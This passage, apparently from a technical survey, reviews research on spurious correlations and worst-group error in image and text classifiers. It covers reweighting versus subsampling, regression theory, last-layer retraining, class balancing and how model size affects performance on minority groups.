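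Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error on all three, whereas with reweighting, larger models had higher worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample of 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with reweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

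Idrissi and colleagues found that the advantage also lasted over long training runs. They say reweighting needs regularization for the reason given above: positive weights don't change which points lie closest to the maximum-margin boundary.

These results fit the memorization account, but they also fit another explanation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit of subsampling in terms of the most extreme points in each group. With one input and two classes, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the outermost point of one class and the outermost point of the other. Larger samples usually contain more extreme points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. The larger class therefore pushes the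 boundary towards the smaller one, and subsampling moves it back. Groups of unequal size within balanced classes tilt the boundary in a similar way.

This second account differs from the memorization account on when subsampling should help. If the data have no tails, as with a uniform distribution, even a small sample comes close to the limit, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling then brings no benefit. In the memorization account, the benefit depends on how clear the spurious feature is compared with the core feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues also report support for their theory on Waterbirds and CelebA, which Sagawa and colleagues used too. We cannot tell from better results with subsampling on those datasets which mechanism is responsible, and both could be at work.

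### Ordinary regression with a spurious feature

Most people train without group weights. The 2020 theorem is of little use for understanding how model size matters in that case, because its small model succeeds only under reweighting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ERM directly. Their model predicts a number and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the correct value.

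Each input has a core part $x$ and a spurious part $s$, with $d$ numbers in each. The correct value $g$ is a weighted sum of the core part plus random noise. The spurious part has no effect on $g$ but is correlated with $x$, as a blue background is with a boat. To measure how much a trained model $f$ relies on the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part with $\tilde{x}$, which comes from an unrelated example:

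$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, g\big)$$

For images, this means replacing the boat in a picture with a random object and checking whether the output still tends towards "boat". A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal{C} = 0$. The larger $\mathcal{C}$ is, the larger the minimum error when objects and backgrounds are independent. If outputs and correct values both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared error on such data is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1 - \mathcal{C}^2}$, which is about 0.27 when $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.5.

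Unregularized linear regression turns out to learn no spurious correlation on average. If $Z$ is the matrix of training inputs and $\varepsilon$ the vector of label noise, the fitted weights are

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top \varepsilon$$

The true weights $\theta^*$ are zero for every spurious input, and the second term averages to zero over the label noise. On average, regression therefore gives the background zero weight, because the background adds no information about the label beyond what the object provides. This formula requires at least as many training examples as inputs ($n \geq 2d$), so it does not apply to an overparameterized model.

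The result changes with ridge regularization, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss. This penalty favors splitting a weight between correlated inputs, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. The smallest example of this effect, worked out here from their formulas, has one core input and one spurious input with a correlation of 0.9 between them, a correct value equal to the core input, and unlimited training data.

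| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | $\mathcal{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

As the penalty grows, the measure $\mathcal{C}$ rises and then falls, as in Bombari and Mondelli's general theorem. It falls because a very strong penalty shrinks the model's whole output. They also prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes the penalty on ordinary test data will therefore choose a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature, because the feature helps on such data.

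Their bounds also suggest that a spurious feature is easier to learn when it varies mainly in a few directions, as a plain background does. They checked this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks by adding noise to everything outside a central square. The more noise they added, the less the regression relied on that outer region.

### A very wide model has a penalty built in

Bombari and Mondelli next turned to a random-features model, $f(z) = \phi(Vz)^\top\theta$. Here $z$ is the full input, $V$ is a fixed random matrix with $p$ rows and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the $p$ weights in $\theta$. They assume that $p$ grows faster than the number of training examples (by more than a factor of $\log^4 n$), that $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, and that $\phi$ meets some technical conditions. Their theorem is that the model's predictions on new inputs approach those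 of linear regression with an effective penalty of

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

The constant $\mu_1$ measures how much of $\phi$ is linear, and $\tilde{\mu}^2$ measures the rest. Without explicit regularization, the second term in the brackets is zero, but the first stays positive however large $p$ becomes. A very wide model trained this way therefore behaves like a regularized linear model and can learn the spurious correlation that unregularized linear regression avoids.

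The paper's experiments used $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, so $2d/n$ is 0.4. For the common function tanh, the paper gives $\tilde{\mu}^2/\mu_1^2$ as roughly 0.1, which makes the effective penalty about 0.04. For a nearly linear function, the ratio is about 0.01 and the penalty about 0.004. The paper reports penalties of 0.05 and 0.005, and rounding could explain the difference. As the theorem predicts, the unregularized tanh model relied on the spurious feature and the nearly linear one hardly did. A two-layer neural network with almost no penalty also still clearly relied on spurious features, both on the boats and trucks and on handwritten digits whose color was correlated with the digit.

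The proof connects this result to memorization. When the model is very wide, its nonlinear part increases each training example's similarity to itself but not to any other example. This lets the model adjust its output on one example while barely affecting the rest, as the noise inputs do in the 2020 model. Because the wide model can fit part of every label this way, its shared features don't have to fit the labels exactly. A ridge penalty has the same effect on a linear model.

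For the very wide models the theorem covers, adding parameters can only lower the effective penalty or leave it unchanged, because the first term in the brackets does not contain $p$ and the second shrinks as $p$ grows. More training examples also lower the penalty. The theorem therefore does not show that reliance on the spurious feature keeps growing with width. The formula supports a comparison between plain linear regression and a very wide nonlinear model, but it does not describe the sizes in between, where worst-group error rose in the 2020 experiments.

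### Why regularization has opposite effects in the two accounts

Strong regularization lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted networks in the earlier experiments. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, however, more regularization increases reliance on the spurious feature over a range of regularization strengths. The two findings are compatible because the set-ups differ in several important ways.

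Group weights probably account for most of the difference. A penalty helped the reweighted networks because it left errors in the rare groups, which the weights then multiplied. Bombari and Mondelli use no group weights, and in the earlier experiments a strong penalty did not help the rare groups under ERM either.

Once the model fits the data, logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, which is why training approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Squared loss has a finite target and penalizes outputs above it, so the weights stop growing.

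The models also differ in where the noise enters. In the 2020 model, the core feature is a noisy measurement of the label, so the spurious feature adds information about the label in the training data, and ERM would use it even with unlimited data and no penalty. In the regression model, the noise is in the label, and the core input contains everything that any input can reveal about the label. This assumption allows unregularized regression to ignore the spurious part. For photographs, it means that the bird's shape is always clear enough to make the background redundant.

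Finally, $\mathcal{C}$ and worst-group error can move in different directions. In the two-input example, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers $\mathcal{C}$ from 0.25 to 0.07 but raises the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight from 76% to 88%. A classifier's predictions depend only on the sign of its output, so shrinking both weights by the same factor would not reduce its error on the minority groups.

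Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, show how much the answer can depend on such choices. They too studied ERM with random features and squared loss, but proved that overparameterization always reduces the minority's error. In their model, the two groups have the same distribution of inputs and differ in how the correct value depends on them, so there is no separate spurious feature to rely on. When they analyzed a plain linear model instead, increasing its size raised the minority's error when noise was low. They set that model aside because it disagreed with published experiments, so the theorem is weaker as independent support for those experiments.

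### Networks that learn their own features

In all these models, the features are fixed in advance. The 2020 theorem assumes one number for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, and a random-features model never changes its matrix $V$. A neural network must first learn to detect the bird, and the background may be easier to detect. Neither theory covers this learning or networks whose features come from pretraining.

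LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a two-layer network that learns its features. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether two of the inputs are equal, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third, spurious input matches the label in most examples. Training strengthens the network's response to the spurious input first, and exponentially fast. The network then classifies those examples with large margins, which leaves little loss to drive further learning, so the core feature stays suppressed.

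If the minority's share shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. The network relies on the spurious feature because it is simpler, a possibility that Sagawa and colleagues had acknowledged but left out of their model. Memorization cannot be the cause, because every training step uses fresh examples.

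The outcome is better when the minority is larger. In simulations with a large enough minority, the response to the spurious input first grew and then shrank, and some neurons began to learn the core feature after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although some neurons still responded mainly to the spurious feature while others responded mainly to the core one.

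## Retraining only the last layer

A network that mistakes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given the bird less weight than the trees. Worst-group error can be the same in both cases, but underweighting should be much easier to fix.

The two faults lie in different parts of the network. The layers before the last turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $e(x)$. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them. With two classes, the last layer amounts to a linear classifier, which computes the score $w \cdot e(x) + b$ and chooses a class by its sign. New values of $w$ and $b$ can correct the mistake if and only if the features contain enough information about the bird.

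### Two repairs after ordinary training

Menon and colleagues trained networks with ERM and then tried two repairs. In plots of the learned features, examples from the same group clustered together reasonably well, which suggested that the features already distinguished the groups. The first repair therefore froze the features and retrained only the last layer, for instance after subsampling the large groups.

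The other repair leaves the whole network alone and changes the decision threshold. The researchers noticed that scores were shifted consistently from one group to another. Suppose that blond men tend to get lower scores than blond women. A single threshold of zero will then miss many of the men. The corrected rule predicts "blond" when

$$w \cdot e(x) + b > t_{a(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ is the spurious attribute, here gender, and each value of it has its own threshold, which the researchers can choose on validation data. This rule needs to know the gender of the person in every new photograph. A refitted classifier does not.

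Both repairs were competitive with methods that change the training itself. Menon and colleagues found that larger models can do better on the worst group after such a repair, but they claim this only for "certain settings" in which the bias is confined to the classification layer.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues developed the refitting idea into a method called deep feature reweighting:

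1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, ignoring the groups.
2. Discard the last layer, run held-out images through the rest of the network and record their features.
3. Balance the groups by subsampling these images, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the features of these balanced images.

The last step is a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

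$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_{i \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot e(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the balanced set. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because Waterbirds provides only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The researchers repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

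The table gives worst-group accuracy. The task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is any mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

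Retraining one layer thus did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets. It lowered average accuracy by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, because the spurious feature helps on data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

Most of the useful features must have come from earlier training rather than from the balanced images. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

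### Birds without backgrounds

A more direct test is to remove the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on normal images and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
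| 50% on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Strengthening the correlation from 50% to 100% lowered accuracy by more than 53 points on normal images but by less than one point on gray ones. The networks could still recognize the birds but made mistakes when the background was associated with the other answer.

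The same thing happened when the researchers reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. After training with a 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The failure therefore doesn't depend on backgrounds being especially easy to learn.

The network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This may explain why a new last layer is enough, since that layer can stop the network from relying on the background by reducing the background's share of the sum.

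The network in the last row of the table was trained only on gray images, which lacked the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. It still lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, which left it close to the network trained with a 95% correlation. Some errors on normal images may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting scenery rather than a learned link between water and waterbirds.

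Pretraining is a bigger complication. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their success on gray images doesn't show that they learned about birds from Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When training started from random parameters, ERM reached only 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 53.9%.

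CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training on biased data teaches the core feature. It has 34 times as many training images, and a network trained from random parameters went from 39.8% to 85.0% after last-layer retraining, only about three points below the result with pretraining.

### Two pictures in one image

Dominoes datasets allow a cleaner test, since each image combines two unrelated pictures. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the dataset, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The version with cars and trucks is called MNIST-CIFAR because its digits come from MNIST and its photographs come from CIFAR-10.

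Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20s on these images from random starting parameters. Even when the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the networks learned the core feature well enough that a retrained last layer could classify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

When the top digit matched the label in 100% of training images, the networks relied entirely on that digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero on all three versions. Retraining the last layer raised this to 99% on the version with sevens and nines, but only to about 61% on MNIST-CIFAR, where guessing would give 50%.

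Even that 61% is not evidence that the network had learned about cars and trucks. As a control, the researchers trained a network only to tell zeros from ones, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves. It scored 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. For clothes and vehicles, the networks trained on full images with a 100% correlation did no better than this control, so general-purpose features for recognizing strokes and edges could account for all of their recovery. A high score after retraining is evidence of what a network learned in its original training only if it beats a suitable control.

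This result is unsurprising, because a network that classifies the top digit perfectly has no errors left to learn about trucks from. The result was milder in a five-class digit task where color matched the label in every training image. There, retraining raised a small network's worst-group accuracy from zero to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for ordinary training without the correlation.

### Memorization also changes the features

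The main method refits the last layer on examples that the network was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead used a balanced subset of the original training data, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments.

They next removed all photographs of blond men from CelebA before training the network, and used them only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, so the features worked better for blond men when the network's initial training included none.

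The likely reason is that a network produces unusual features for the rare images it was trained on. In plots of Waterbirds features, minority training images lay apart from minority test images, so a classifier fitted to the training images receives different features at test time. This fits the earlier evidence that large networks memorize their minority examples, but it also shows that the damage can extend beyond the last layer.

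### Noise in the core feature

Waterbirds also favors last-layer retraining because the bird nearly always determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied the opposite case, where the core feature is noisier than the spurious one.

They analyzed a two-layer linear network in which the label is a core signal plus noise with variance $\eta^2_{\mathrm{core}}$, and the spurious feature is a copy of the label plus noise with variance $\eta^2_{\mathrm{spu}}$. The lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature a share

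$$\alpha = \frac{\eta^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}{\eta^2_{\mathrm{core}} + \eta^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is 0.8. If it has twice the standard deviation, $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Retraining the last layer can fall short because the network learns the core and spurious features as a mixture. If a single learned feature contains only 20% of the core signal, the new last layer has to multiply it by five to recover the full signal, which also multiplies the noise from the spurious part by five. Ye and colleagues proved that retraining comes close to the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but has much higher error than the best possible when the core noise is much larger.

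They then flipped some labels in real datasets to make the core feature noisier, and measured whether training on the biased data improved on the original ImageNet features. On Waterbirds without added noise, training raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining by 1.8 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, training lowered this accuracy by 5.5 points. Training was already harmful at 6%, just above the background's 5% error rate. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

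These losses are moderate. With 10% noise on Waterbirds, the retrained network still classified 87.6% of the worst group correctly, though Ye and colleagues used an easier measure with only two groups, one for each background. They raised this to 92.4% by freezing a quarter of the features, chosen without using the labels, before training the others.

### A simple spurious feature slows learning

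Even a core feature with no noise may take a long time to learn. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) controlled the difficulty of each feature exactly. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten inputs, each either 1 or −1. The spurious feature was the product of four other inputs and matched the label in 90% of examples.

The network learned the four-input product first. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. A network that relies on it as well as possible gives the right answer a probability of $\lambda$ in those examples and $1-\lambda$ in the others. The average shortfall from certainty, which drives further learning, is

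$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without a spurious correlation, it would start at 1/2. The correlation therefore multiplies the signal for learning the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.36 when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and about 0.04 when $\lambda$ is 0.99.

With unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even at 0.99. With limited data, slow learning led to worse performance. The result is more hopeful than the analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which the core feature stayed suppressed when the minority was rare enough, but the two studies used different tasks and training conditions.

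Qiu and colleagues also found that some individual neurons responded to the core inputs and others to the spurious ones, and that the spurious neurons remained after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on those neurons. Their theory suggests that spurious neurons take up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature. That would be a reason to prefer larger networks, but this effect of size is a theoretical implication and has not been measured.

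Features of photographs may be harder to separate. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) compares how much a network's features change when the core part of an image changes and when the spurious part does. In the convolutional layers, the same channels respond to both parts, but at different positions in the image. A ResNet averages each channel over all positions before the last layer, which would mix the bird with its background, and retraining the last layer can't fully undo that mixing.

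Texture bias is an example of this limit. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised that share to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### The need for data that break the correlation

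Last-layer retraining also requires knowing the spurious feature and finding examples where it predicts the wrong label. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) show in *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* that wrong labels for the spurious feature reduce the benefit, whether the retraining balances the data by subsampling or by giving some examples extra weight.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining the last layer could greatly improve worst-group accuracy even when the worst group made up only a small part of the retraining data. Holding back some of the training set to retrain the last layer could beat training on the whole set with ERM. They still used group labels to choose between models.

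How the data are balanced matters even when only one layer is retrained. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% worst-group accuracy when they discarded held-out images from the larger groups, but only 67.7% when they kept every image and sampled each group equally often. The two procedures also differed in other ways, such as the penalty. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* similarly reports that repeating or upweighting examples from a smaller class often makes worst-group accuracy collapse on imbalanced datasets.

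### What size changes

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to measure the quality of a network's features. Accuracy after retraining mainly reflects that quality, whereas accuracy before retraining also depends on how the last layer weights the features.

By this measure, most of group DRO's success comes from the last layer. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% before retraining, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After retraining, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Regularization showed a similar pattern on CelebA, where networks trained without a penalty on large weights had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. Early stopping also did little to improve the features, although reweighting often fails without it.

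Architecture and pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. The researchers trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Before retraining, average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 51%. ConvNeXt XLarge, a much larger network, had a higher average accuracy but a lower worst-group accuracy.

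After retraining, the models with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy, up to 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. These models differed in design and pretraining data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra parameters. On Waterbirds, much of the advantage came from pretraining. One large ConvNeXt reached 94.0% before any training on the dataset and 94.3% after. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks can do better on the worst group even without retraining.

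A network can therefore learn information without relying on it, and extra parameters can affect learning and reliance differently. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, models of every size used the same frozen ResNet-18, but large reweighted models did worse on the rare groups. The added parameters changed only how the models used the information about the birds that ResNet-18 provided.

The CelebA experiment is harder to interpret because Sagawa and colleagues widened the whole network, which could have changed both the features and the weights the last layer gives them. Menon and colleagues found that larger models can do better after a correction, which suggests that extra size doesn't necessarily make the features worse. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure worst-group accuracy at each model size before and after refitting the last layer on held-out, balanced data.

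## Fine-tuning larger pretrained networks

People who need an image classifier usually take a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it with ERM, often without knowing which groups their data contain. Few train one from random parameters and weight each group by its rarity. Pham and colleagues studied how the size of a pretrained network affects its performance on the worst group after fine-tuning with ERM.

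They varied the depth of ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, and of VGG networks, an older design for image tasks. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and of MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, and both the depth and width of BERT. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA hair-color task, and a second CelebA task in which the network detects lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings. For ResNet and BERT, they compared pretrained networks with ones that started from random parameters. They trained every network until its average training accuracy was at or close to 100%.

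Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on either CelebA task. Networks trained from random parameters neither improved nor worsened with size on any task.

The paper reports that moving from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 lowered worst-group error on Waterbirds by "approximately 18.39%". It plots the two error rates without giving their exact values, so the drop could be in percentage points or relative to the original error. If the error started at 50%, for example, it would fall to 31.6% under the first reading and 40.8% under the second.

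Increasing network size was much less effective than using group labels. Pham and colleagues report 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for one of their ERM networks, compared with 84.6% for group DRO in the 2019 experiments. They recommend larger pretrained networks only to people who have no group labels.

These results are consistent with the 2020 experiments, where increasing model size hurt only because it removed the advantage that reweighting gave small models. Pham and colleagues didn't use reweighting, so their small networks didn't have that advantage.

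Pretraining may also explain why size helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. ImageNet's classes include dozens of kinds of bird but no hair colors, so a network that learned more from ImageNet should recognize birds better but not hair color much better. The last-layer experiments fit this explanation. One large ConvNeXt did as well on Waterbirds before training on the dataset as after, while pretraining added only about three points on CelebA.

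A small, informal replication found a similar but weaker pattern. The research notes *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022) cover pretrained ResNets of several sizes trained with ERM, with results averaged over 11 random seeds. The gap between groups did not shrink consistently with size on CelebA, but there was "a bit of a relationship" on Waterbirds. According to the notes, the training settings on CelebA may have been poorly chosen. Pham and colleagues' results have a similar weakness, because they used the same settings for every size within a series, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

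### Three ways to balance the classes

People without group labels can still balance the classes, and LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- Subsampling discards examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
- Upsampling keeps every example but draws from both classes equally often, so examples from the smaller class come up repeatedly.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by $\gamma = n_{\mathrm{large}}/n_{\mathrm{small}}$, the ratio of the class sizes.

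The ratio $\gamma$ is 3.31 for Waterbirds, 5.71 for CelebA and 7.85 for CivilComments. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size. Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on average.

LaBonte and colleagues trained without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual. Upweighting and upsampling each caused worst-group accuracy to collapse on both CelebA and CivilComments.

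They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest group of the smaller class. On CelebA, if each of the 20 passes keeps its normal length, upsampling shows the network each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and every other photograph about 12 times. The 22,880 photographs of blond women still provide plenty of variety, but there are only 1,387 of blond men, so the network may learn to recognize those photographs individually.

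This also fits the theory of reweighting, in which the weights on training examples lose their influence once a network fits every example, but that theory describes the end of a very long training run. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that even a retrained last layer approached the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly. Overfitting could therefore remove the benefit of the weights much earlier than the point the theory describes.

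Balancing the groups themselves doesn't prevent the problem. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* reports that worst-group accuracy fell sharply on CelebA and CivilComments when ResNet-50 and BERT models trained with upsampled or upweighted groups. Upweighting also made worst-group accuracy collapse on MultiNLI. These experiments are closer to the 2020 ones, which also weighted groups, and show a similar failure in pretrained networks.

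### Why subsampling helps on CelebA and hurts on Waterbirds

Subsampling the classes avoids repeated examples, but its effect depends on which groups lose data. The table gives the average number of images that would remain in each group.

| Dataset | Group | Before | After subsampling the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 11,717 |
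| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |

On CelebA, all the discarded images come from the two largest groups, so blond men rise from 0.9% of the training images to 2.9%. Men make up the same share of blond people as before, but errors on blond men now count for more in the average loss.

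On Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, and a small group of them appear on water. Subsampling removes more than two thirds of these images, so landbirds fall from 14.8% of the birds on water to 5.0%. Waterbirds become a larger share of the birds on land, but their number stays at 56. Subsampling therefore removes many of the examples that train the network not to rely on water, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell.

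Their compromise, mixture balancing, discards only part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. On Waterbirds, the best version kept two landbirds for every waterbird, which left about 111 landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a three-to-one mixture was best, at 77.6%. On CelebA, plain subsampling was best, at 74.1%. Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to these same choices on all three datasets.

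Hill and colleagues provide more evidence that class balancing works by changing the proportions of the groups. In their experiments, retraining the last layer didn't improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data. When class-balanced retraining helped, it was mainly because balancing the classes also made the groups more equal.

### Size with and without balanced classes

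To vary network size, LaBonte and colleagues then fine-tuned six versions of ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters) on the image tasks and five versions of BERT on the language tasks. The paper's text gives 101 million parameters as the upper limit, but its table lists 109 million for the largest BERT.

With the best balancing method for each dataset, larger models generally did better on the worst group. The paper reports gains of up to 12% for models that fitted every training example and up to 40% for models that did not. Figures in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a thesis by one of the researchers, show that the 12% is in percentage points. With mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest, a gain of 11.9 points, or 17% in relative terms. The 40% is presumably in points too.

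The larger gain is harder to interpret. BERT never fitted all of MultiNLI at any size, and LaBonte and colleagues argue that this is why size helped so much there. But BERT with 4.4 million parameters is a much weaker language model than BERT with 109 million, and average accuracy also rose with size, so some of the improvement on the worst group may reflect better general language ability rather than less reliance on negation words.

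Increasing model size didn't help, or did harm, when the researchers left the classes unbalanced or used an unsuitable balancing method. In the clearest case, LaBonte and colleagues report in a conference poster that the wrong balancing technique could make large models' worst-group accuracy collapse on CivilComments. The thesis adds that scaling without balancing can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10%, though it doesn't name the dataset. Pham and colleagues' finding that size doesn't hurt under ERM may therefore not extend beyond the tasks they tested, which did not include CivilComments.

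The effect of size also depended on the architecture. LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of size much larger, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones, whereas ConvNeXt-V2 models improved with size.

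LaBonte and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a 2020 study in which larger models did worse. They mistakenly attribute that result to ERM on imbalanced classes, when the 2020 study used reweighting. The closest method in their own study is upweighting, which also performed poorly. On this reading, the two studies agree more than LaBonte and colleagues suggest.

With suitable class balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising as models grew well past the interpolation threshold, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the spurious features in the two image datasets may be unclear enough, relative to the core features, that increasing model size does no harm. But Sagawa and colleagues found harm on the same two datasets, so the images alone can't explain the result. Fine-tuning a pretrained network may make the core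 feature clearer, and balancing classes puts less weight on the rarest groups than balancing groups does.

Some disadvantage for the rare groups persisted even with balanced classes. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely the features of each group varied, using the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of the group's covariance matrix. This is the variance in the direction where the features vary most. For each class $y$, they calculated

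$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group})}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group})}$$

The ratio was at least 1 in every case except one training run on CelebA, so the minority group's features were usually more spread out. The class with the larger ratio tended to have the larger accuracy gap between its groups. Greater spread could make a group harder to classify, but this correlation doesn't show that it caused the errors. The measurements cover only one size of each architecture, so they can't explain the effect of size.

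### Newer image networks

Studies from 2026 extend the comparison to much larger networks, but mostly keep the pretrained features frozen instead of fine-tuning them. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features of each of two DINOv2 networks, one with 21 million parameters and one with 1.1 billion. DINOv2 networks are pretrained on images without labels. The paper also applied deep feature reweighting, listed as "group-balanced" in the table below.

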